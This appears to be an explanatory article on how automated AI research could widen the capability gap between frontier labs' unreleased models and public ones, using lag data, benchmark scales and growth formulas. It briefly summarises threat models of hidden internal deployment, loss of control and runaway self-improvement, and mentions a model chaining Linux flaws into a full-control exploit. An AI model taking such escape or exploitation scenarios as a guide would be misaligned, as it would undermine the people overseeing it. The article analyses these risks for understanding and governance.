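# Capability gaps between AI labs and the outside world if AI accelerates AI research

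## What is the gap, and who is on each side of it?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their staff can use a new model for weeks or months before its public release, while everyone else uses an older one. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and the best model the public can use. A gap between two groups can also be measured as a lag, the time between one group getting a capability and the other getting it.

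Most industries test products before selling them, but the delay matters more in AI because a model that writes software can help build the next model. If that help speeds up research, the lab with the newest model may pull further ahead before releasing it. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, Toner, Beers and colleagues list a widening gap between public systems and those inside companies as a possible result of faster research. They expect that this gap would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks. Outsiders also depend on the labs for most of what they know about the technology, as KSL pointed out in November 2026 in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

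### Where the concern came from

Toner and colleagues trace the idea of machines that improve machines to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Two publications from April 2025 turned attention to who could use such machines in the meantime.

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds models mainly to speed up its own research. OpenBrain keeps a model named Agent-2 in house, and only a small group of staff and officials, plus some foreign spies, know what it can do. In July 2027 the public gets Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of a model that OpenBrain's staff have had for months. By September the company has Agent-4. The scenario is a fictional forecast and isn't evidence about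 real labs, but it gives a concrete example of the gap, in which each model reaches the public when the lab already has a better one.

The other was *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It argued that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. It warned of loss of control and a hidden build-up of power, and found hardly any governance of internal use. It also acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how labs used their own systems.

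When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) noted that the public would not get that model for months.

### From pretraining to general release

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a lab runs a very large body of text through a network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next word well. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the lab trains this raw model to follow instructions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the lab trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Labs also train models on tasks in simulated environments.

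Internal use, or internal deployment, begins when staff start working with the model. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. With restricted access, the lab gives chosen outsiders access to the model, such as safety testers, a government body or a few customers. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. A lab may also publish the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

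GPT-4 shows how these stages overlap. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model "finished training in August of 2022". That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe early versions for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. OpenAI released the model publicly on 14 March 2023, according to LifeArchitect's reference page *GPT-4*, and Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reported the launch the next day. The lag was about seven months, though the LifeArchitect page quotes OpenAI as counting eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

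The seven months are probably counted from the end of pretraining, since OpenAI went on improving the model after it "finished training" in August 2022. The company distinguished an early version, fine-tuned only to follow instructions, from the launch version, which it had also trained to be more helpful and less harmful. Counting from the end of pretraining gives a longer lag than counting from the first version that staff could do useful work with. Both lags include time that OpenAI spent making the model safer to sell, so we can't infer from a lag alone why a lab waited.

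Some models are never released. In 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and came across a model from 2022 that the company had not released.

### How much of the research AI does

How staff use a model internally determines whether the gap reinforces itself. AI R&D automation means using AI to do some or all of the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. Toner and colleagues use the term for everything from modest assistance to "full automation", where AI systems drive the entire process.

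In the simplest case, a researcher asks a model to explain unfamiliar code or find a bug. A researcher can also hand over a whole piece of engineering. One lab employee at the workshop described using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Agents go further, as they are models that act through software over many steps with little supervision. An agent that ran a whole experiment would pick a hypothesis, design the test, write the code, monitor the run, interpret the result and decide what to try next.

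Toner and colleagues split these tasks between two kinds of job. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor runs and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas to test with scarce computing power. In mid-2025, AI appeared to help most with engineering. The pattern held in early 2026, when METR examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but did markedly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment. A lab can therefore automate most of its coding and still need people to choose which projects to pursue.

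### Four groups outside

**The public and paying customers** get a model at general release, in the version the lab chooses to offer. They may not notice how much it differs from its predecessor. OpenAI wrote on its *GPT-4* launch page that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation and showed only when a task was complex enough. A gap that is large for a chemist or programmer can look small to someone who wants help with a letter.

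**Rival labs** are outsiders to each other but have internal models of their own. The gap that matters to them is between one lab's unreleased model and another's, and almost nobody can compare the two. METR had access to the most capable internal models of four companies in early 2026 but, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), took care not to invite comparisons between them.

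**Academics and users of open-weight models** can buy the same access as any customer. With open weights, they can also examine and modify a model directly, on whatever hardware they can afford. They often lack details of how the leading models were made. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can at least measure how far open-weight models trail, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists each model's accessibility next to its score. A model still inside a lab can appear in such a table only if the lab releases its results.

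**Governments and third-party evaluators** sometimes see a model before release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with companies to test frontier models for national security risks before deployment, though Delaney and Acharya judged in 2025 that policymakers were still "flying blind" about what labs had internally. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its internal evidence. One of them, METR, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the labs for access. Officials and evaluators can therefore know about a model without having the right to use it in their own work, and they may not be free to tell others about it.

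### Capability, access and knowledge

"The gap" can mean several things. The capability gap is the difference between what the best internal model and the best public model can do. The access gap is about who may use a given model, in which version, and with how much computing power. The knowledge gap is about who knows what the model can do.

Labs and customers can have different access even to the same model. Stix and colleagues point out that a system used internally may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get. Safeguards differed for GPT-4, whose early version gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than the launch version. A lab that runs many copies of a model for long stretches also gets more research out of it than a customer with a monthly subscription. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,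 quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as putting the labs' advantage in computing power at "like 10,000x". The quote includes no calculation, so the figure is best read as meaning that the advantage is very large.

Events at Anthropic in 2026 show that the access gap can widen while the knowledge gap narrows. The company finished training one model in July, another in August to September, and a third in September to October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. None had been released when METR published its review of the company on 5 November, so the access gap had widened because staff had tools that nobody outside could use. The review narrowed the knowledge gap by making public that these models existed and that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's capabilities were improving at about twice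 their earlier rate. Outsiders still could not use the models.

The gap narrowed only partway. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR's staff now know things about Anthropic's models that the rest of the outside world does not.

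### Two scales for measuring the gap

Measuring the capability gap between two models requires a scale that covers both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. Points on one scale are not equivalent to points on the other.

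The logic resembles that of an IQ test. The statistician assumes that each model has some underlying ability and each benchmark some difficulty, then looks for the values that best reproduce the observed results. In the simplest version, a model whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty by *d* succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

At *d* = 0 that is 50%, at *d* = 1 it is 73% and at *d* = 2 it is 88%. A model with a higher score should therefore do better across the benchmarks as a whole, though not necessarily on every one. A 10-point lead does not mean that a model is 10% smarter.

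Equal steps on the scale also need not be equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that someone whose chance of outscoring you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% to 88% has not gained two equal units of mathematical ability. The spacing comes from the statistical model. This matters most for claims about speed, since "twice as fast" assumes that a point means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including ECI. Agreement between measures may not be independent confirmation, because, as *General capability* argues, developers and benchmarks shape each other, so several measures can share one distortion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a related concern from METR that the AECI rests on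 tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement.

Small differences in scores can also be noise. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38, so a lead of two or three points over a similar model is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is more capable.

Converting a capability gap in points into a lag in months requires a rate of progress. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a 5-point gap is a lag of four months. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same gap is a lag of two months. If the lag instead stays at four months, the capability gap doubles to 10 points. A claim that the gap is "growing" is therefore ambiguous without a unit.

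Log-perplexity measures something narrower: how badly a model predicts the next piece of text or code that it did not see in training. Text reaches a model in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a passage of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a log-perplexity of 2.30, using natural logarithms, and one that manages one in nine has 2.20. A drop of 0.1 thus amounts to about one fewer option in ten to choose from.

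The measure is useful because a lab can take it straight after pretraining, before training the model to follow instructions or take tests, but it therefore misses whatever post-training adds. Two values are comparable only if they come from the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement if a lab keeps its test text private. Useful ability also does not improve in proportion to the measure. The essay on the missing y-axis compares prediction to reaction time in people, which is correlated with intelligence but not proportional to it. A drop of 0.1 may make little difference to most tasks but determine whether the model can do one particular task at all.

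## How far ahead are the labs' internal models now?

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". OpenAI had just begun training its next frontier models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*, so the gap may have been unusually small when she spoke. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, took her remark as confirmation that progress had plateaued. By August 2025, though, OpenAI had the gold-medal mathematics model that its customers would not get for months. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed unreleased models, with some dates and scores.

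### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to more than 40 organisations so they could find security flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Anthropic had already been testing the model internally and with a smaller group of outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the model's internal access and its release separately.

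Claude Opus 4.6, the best Anthropic model available to the public at the time, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands". The ratio of the two figures doesn't measure the gap between the models, because his is an estimate of what Mythos Preview could find and the 500 is a count of flaws Opus 4.6 had already found. The models also differed in kind, because Mythos Preview could write the code to exploit the flaws it found. In one test it linked several flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that would give a hacker complete control of a machine.

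Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates Mythos Preview's time horizon from its ECI score. It starts from Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The rise in ECI score from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview corresponds to about 2.86 doublings of the horizon, and 12 × 2^2.86 is about 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. Mythos Preview was announced two months after Opus 4.6 was released. The 87-hour figure is an extrapolation that assumes the usual relation between ECI score and time horizon still holds for a model this strong.

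Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview even earlier. During those nine weeks, a few dozen organisations had access to more capable AI than the public did, and Anthropic's own AI was at least as capable as theirs.

Rivals may have been much closer to Anthropic's internal model than their public products suggested. Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities within six to 18 months, but a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising one, which it planned to offer to a small set of companies.

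### Anthropic's Models 1 to 4

Anthropic disclosed two more models, Model 1 and Model 2, in a Risk Report on 14 August. Model 1 was roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, then the top of Anthropic's range, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) presented both models as successors to it. Anthropic did not expect to use Model 1 widely, even inside the company. Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, and Anthropic had no plans to release it.

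Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 varied by test. According to Zvi's blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher on the AECI, about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

Zvi guesses that the AECI figure is too low, because Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work without adding the general skills that many benchmarks test. That would explain why Model 2's lead looks larger on the research test. But Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower on that test than the older Mythos Preview, so either Mythos 5 was worse at research work or the test can be off by several points. If the test was off, some of Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is noise, and its 8-point lead over Mythos Preview is the safer figure.

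Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Zvi infers from this that Model 2 is probably several releases ahead for internal purposes. That seems too strong, because the comparison only sets an upper limit on the size of the jump.

The scores could also understate the improvement. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios. When two models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores cannot show how much better one of them is.

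Models 3 and 4, which METR's November review disclosed, came soon after. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic gave METR codenames that differ from the ones it uses internally. If Anthropic later sells one of these models under a Claude name, outsiders may not be able to tell which one it is.

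The table lists these models alongside GPT-4 and the unreleased OpenAI model that produced the mathematics results discussed below. For an unreleased model, the lag is measured up to the last date in the release column.

| Model | Training finished or first internal use | Disclosed | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, for comparison | Finished training August 2022 | March 2023 | General release 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
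| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use before 7 April 2026 | Announced 7 April 2026, after press reports | More than 40 organisations on 7 April 2026; related Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 | More than 9 weeks to Fable 5 |
| Anthropic Model 1 | Existed by 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | No wide deployment expected as of 14 August 2026 | At least 1 month |
| Anthropic Model 2 | Finished training July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
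| Anthropic Model 3 | Finished training August–September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
| Anthropic Model 4 | Finished training September–October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | Up to 2 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | In internal use by September 2026 | September 2026 | Unreleased in October 2026 | At least several weeks |

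None of the 2026 lags had reached GPT-4's seven months, but AI may now progress more in a month than it did then. At the doubled rate that METR estimated for Anthropic, a delay of three and a half months represents as much progress as seven months did at the earlier rate. Anthropic also finished three models between July and October, so its staff could move on to a better model while outsiders were still waiting for the previous one.

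Public models also improved. Anthropic published a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before thezvi wrote about METR's review. Model 2's lead over the best public model in November was therefore probably smaller than its lead over Mythos 5 in July. By November, the gap that matters is between Model 4 and the public models, and neither of Model 2's two scores measures it.

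### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

OpenAI has disclosed its progress using a different measure. In late 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards on OpenAI's internal code. He said publishing the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but was justified because shared safety measures were urgent.

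GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability each model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The score fell nearly twice as much from GPT-4 to the mathematics model as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Most of the fall came after GPT-5.2. Zvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, then a "huge leap" from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. That last step is the pretraining gap between OpenAI's internal and public models. Pachocki described the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as still to come and expected "further transformative capabilities" there, so OpenAI's best internal model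 presumably still scored above 0.70 when he published.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model, which divides text into tokens in the same way, on the same test text and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said that was roughly comparable to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the mathematics model was about 0.06 better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap three-quarters as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

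Pachocki acknowledged that other labs' figures would be hard to compare. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the prediction error by the length of the text, so the result doesn't depend on how a model splits the text into tokens. Labs would still need a shared test set. Anthropic has published no such figures. Zvi urged it to, but thought securities law might make publication difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

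OpenAI also admits that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value, and that the measure misses what post-training adds. A model that reasons step by step before answering can do far more than one that doesn't, with no improvement in log-perplexity. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly identical scores, so anyone judging by the chart alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, which came from post-training. A lab could therefore have a large internal lead that this measure doesn't show.

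The reverse is possible too, because the scale has a floor. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, and OpenAI does not know how much of its test code is like that. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller drops will correspond to larger gains in ability. A difference of 0.06 may therefore reflect a larger difference in ability at 0.76 than it did at 0.91.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible because OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Zvi also relays a narrower concern about OpenAI's switch, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to a tokeniser with about twice as many entries. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they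 are and the flat part of the curve would be too flat. The switch cannot explain the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the same tokeniser throughout that period. Code that earlier OpenAI models helped to write could be unusually easy for later ones to predict, which would exaggerate the fall, but there is no public evidence on how much of the test set is such code.

OpenAI attributes the 2026 fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation.

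### What the mathematics shows

Mathematics lets outsiders check claims about an internal model without access to it. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what found it, and anyone with enough skill can examine it. The most reliable check uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that govern how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind that claim, many with Lean proofs, and cautioned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Two months after the September announcement, the Navier–Stokes proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they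 had not yet fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

It is harder to say how much of the result came from a better model. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers, including Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were close to a solution. Buckmaster said that OpenAI reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge were following with Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. If Buckmaster is right, two mathematicians with AI tools were most of the way to a solution, and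 part of OpenAI's advantage was the number of agents it could afford to run.

Anthropic's first result came in August, from an unreleased version of Claude, and concerned the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If they do, there is a firm limit on the error in the usual estimate of how many primes there are below a given number. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of these zeros known to lie on the line.

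An Anthropic employee had told the model to really try to solve the problem. According to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*, the model then worked on its own for about a day and a half, divided the job among 60 sub-agents, tried 650 ideas and produced 31 million tokens of output. Some of the agents developed the argument and drafted a paper while others looked for mistakes. Anthropic's mathematicians checked the result first, and it was then checked with Lean, a proof assistant. This is the clearest case of a mathematical result from a model that the public could not use, although the named people who vouched for it worked for Anthropic.

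At the time, Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a full proof. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had one. He posted a four-page note with the proof in Lean, and said writing it out in full had produced more than 250,000 pages. By his account, he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A timeline he attributes to Claude runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

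Mathematicians began checking the proof at once. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, verified the Lean code on his own computer and had seen at least three more verifications by professional mathematicians, Eisenstadt and Metz reported on 21 November in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Lean confirms that each step follows from the one before, but experts must still confirm that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis and that the code, an archive of about 175,000 files, contains no hidden assumptions. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, called the claim monumental, but he had seen only Alpöge's remarks and had asked for a manuscript. The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize.

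International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he used, so even if the proof is flawless, it is unclear what it shows about the gap. Model 4 finished training in September or October, so an Anthropic employee could have had access to it for most of the work. But if he used a model that any customer can buy, the proof is evidence only of what public models can do with an expert in charge and plenty of computing power, not of how far ahead the internal models are.

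A mistaken announcement from October 2025 is a reason to wait for the experts. OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, replied that the model had only found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. Alpöge's claim has better initial support because outsiders could run what he released on the first day.

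### Exploratory models and share sales

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of these. That is plausible, since every lab must train models that never become products, as Anthropic did in 2022. An unreleased model is therefore not in itself a sign that a lab is hiding a breakthrough. But "exploratory" is an odd word for Model 2, which staff used heavily to write code and generate training data, and which gave Anthropic's researchers a better tool than the company's customers had.

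A more suspicious reading is that the companies are advertising. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* noted that the figures in *When AI builds itself* were self-reported and unaudited, and came days after Anthropic had filed to go public. A company about to sell shares gains from looking far ahead. The figures include results from a test in which models make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

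The timing of the Riemann announcement fits this reading less well than it first appears to. Alpöge published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and he acknowledged "an obvious cynical view" of the timing but called it false. He says he had the proof the previous weekend, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, and learned that there was "a constraint to respect". If he did wait until the shares were trading, the news cannot have helped Anthropic sell them at a higher price. It could still have supported the share price afterwards, which was falling towards the offer price of $83 that Friday morning.

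METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the best evidence that the internal lead is not mainly publicity. According to a statement by Sam McCandlish, reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers and was completely free to form its own conclusions. Drawing on a private version of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic said they had not reached.

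METR still worked from data that Anthropic chose to share, including scores Anthropic had computed itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to read it. An outsider can be confident that Models 2, 3 and 4 exist and that METR took their scores seriously, but must take Anthropic's word for the exact size of the models' lead.

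The unreleased models also make only a modest difference to the overall trend. According to thezvi, including the recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. The uncertainty range for the higher estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the estimate made without those models.

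## How would automated research widen the gap?

If AI does more of a lab's research, the lab's lead can grow for four reasons. Its staff work with a better model than outsiders have, each improvement helps produce the next, more progress happens during the same delay before release, and the lab can run far more copies of a research agent than outsiders can afford. None of this requires full automation. If a lab speeds up, the gap will widen unless it also releases its models sooner.

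### A better tool

Researchers inside a frontier lab can use its unreleased model, while equally skilled researchers outside use the best one they can buy. Toner and colleagues give two reasons why insiders may also get more out of any given model. Insiders built the model, so they know which tasks suit it, and AI research is the work they know best, so they tend to make their models good at it. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

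Call the insiders' acceleration *m*_in and the outsiders' *m*_out, and let *g* be the rate at which both progressed before they had AI help. The gap between them then grows at

(*m*_in − *m*_out) × *g*.

Suppose *g* is 15 ECI points a year, the unreleased model doubles the insiders' pace, and the released one speeds up the outsiders by a fifth. The gap grows by (2 − 1.2) × 15 = 12 points a year, or one point a month. If the lab releases its model after six months and has nothing better by then, both groups progress at the same pace and the gap stays at 6 points. If the lab is already using a stronger model, as Anthropic was in 2026, the gap keeps growing.

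The formula fits a university group, a start-up or any other rival that depends on released tools, though it leaves out what such rivals learn from the leader, for example by distillation. It fits another frontier lab less well, because that lab has its own internal models and its acceleration may be close to the leader's. But in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect that if progress becomes self-reinforcing, even developers with fairly similar technical skill could end up with models of very different capability.

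### Each improvement speeds up the next

A better model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and does even more. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic because the leading lab is best able to extend its lead.

The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) explains why the feedback loop runs through the lab as a whole, and only weakly through a single model or researcher. A model's research skill is only one of many things that determine how good its successor will be. A researcher who works faster improves the lab's models in general, but rarely gets a better tool as a direct result. A lab can close the loop deliberately because it knows which steps slow it down, can record what its researchers do and train models to do the same, and can move staff and chips to wherever they help most. A customer who uses the same model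 to write accounting software gets the software sooner, but doesn't get a better model.

### The same lag covers more progress

If a lab always releases its models after a lag *L*, the public is always *L* behind. The internal-public gap is therefore the progress the lab makes in that time:

gap = *m* × *g* × *L*,

where *m* is the lab's average acceleration over the lag. The table works this out for *g* = 15 ECI points a year and a lag of three months.

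| Acceleration *m* | Gap in ECI points | Same gap as a ratio of effective compute | Lag that would keep the gap at 3.75 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.8 times | 3 months |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.2 times | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 10 | 37.5 | About 320 times | 9 days |

GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 are about 33 points apart on Epoch AI's index. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a routine three-month delay before release would put a lab's insiders more than 33 points ahead of the public. To keep the gap at its earlier size, the lab would have to test and release each model in nine days.

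These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Index points may not be comparable across levels, since their spacing comes from a statistical model. An AI model 37.5 points above today's best would also be far beyond anything the benchmarks have measured. Equal steps in capability may not be equally useful for research, either. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

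The third column expresses the gap in effective compute, which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the methods. A method that needs half the computing power for the same result doubles effective compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with an increase of about 15 ECI points in Epoch AI's data. A 37.5-point gap would therefore be like the difference between two models trained with the same methods, one with about 320 times as much computing power as the other. This conversion assumes that the past relationship continues to hold.

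### More copies of the researcher

Once a lab has a model that can do research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the effect on a lab with 1,000 human researchers. They assume that the lab runs its models on chips that together perform 10^21 operations a second and that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15. If the models are as efficient as people, the lab gains the equivalent of a million researchers. That's roughly 30 copies for each human researcher, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

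Automated research would speed up progress by much less than it increases research labor, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work and share a limited supply of chips for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's simplest calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. If they also think 30 times as fast, that multiplies the speed of progress by another 30^0.5 = 5.5. This second factor is larger because a fast thinker doesn't duplicate their own work. Together, the two make progress about 15 times as fast.

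The same exponents give an estimate of how much speed outsiders lose by running fewer copies. A group with the same model but a hundredth as many copies would progress at about a quarter of the lab's speed, since 100^0.3 is about 4. Even Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times the computing power, if the lab used it all to run copies, would make the lab only about 16 times faster. That is still a large advantage, and releasing the model wouldn't remove it.

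Labs are already shifting computing power this way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The starting share isn't public, so the share could still have been small after the increase.

### When does progress feed on itself?

The gap formula takes the acceleration *m* as given. Economists have a standard model of research that describes how *m* would change over time. Let *S* be the level of a lab's software, meaning everything that improves AI apart from more chips, and let *R* be the amount of research it does. Then

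growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β).

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for good ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If β is 0.25, each doubling of *S* slows further progress by about 16%, unless the lab does more research.

With human researchers, *R* grows only as fast as the lab can hire. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more research, because the same chips run more or better AI researchers. *R* is then proportional to *S*, and the equation becomes

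growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ − β).

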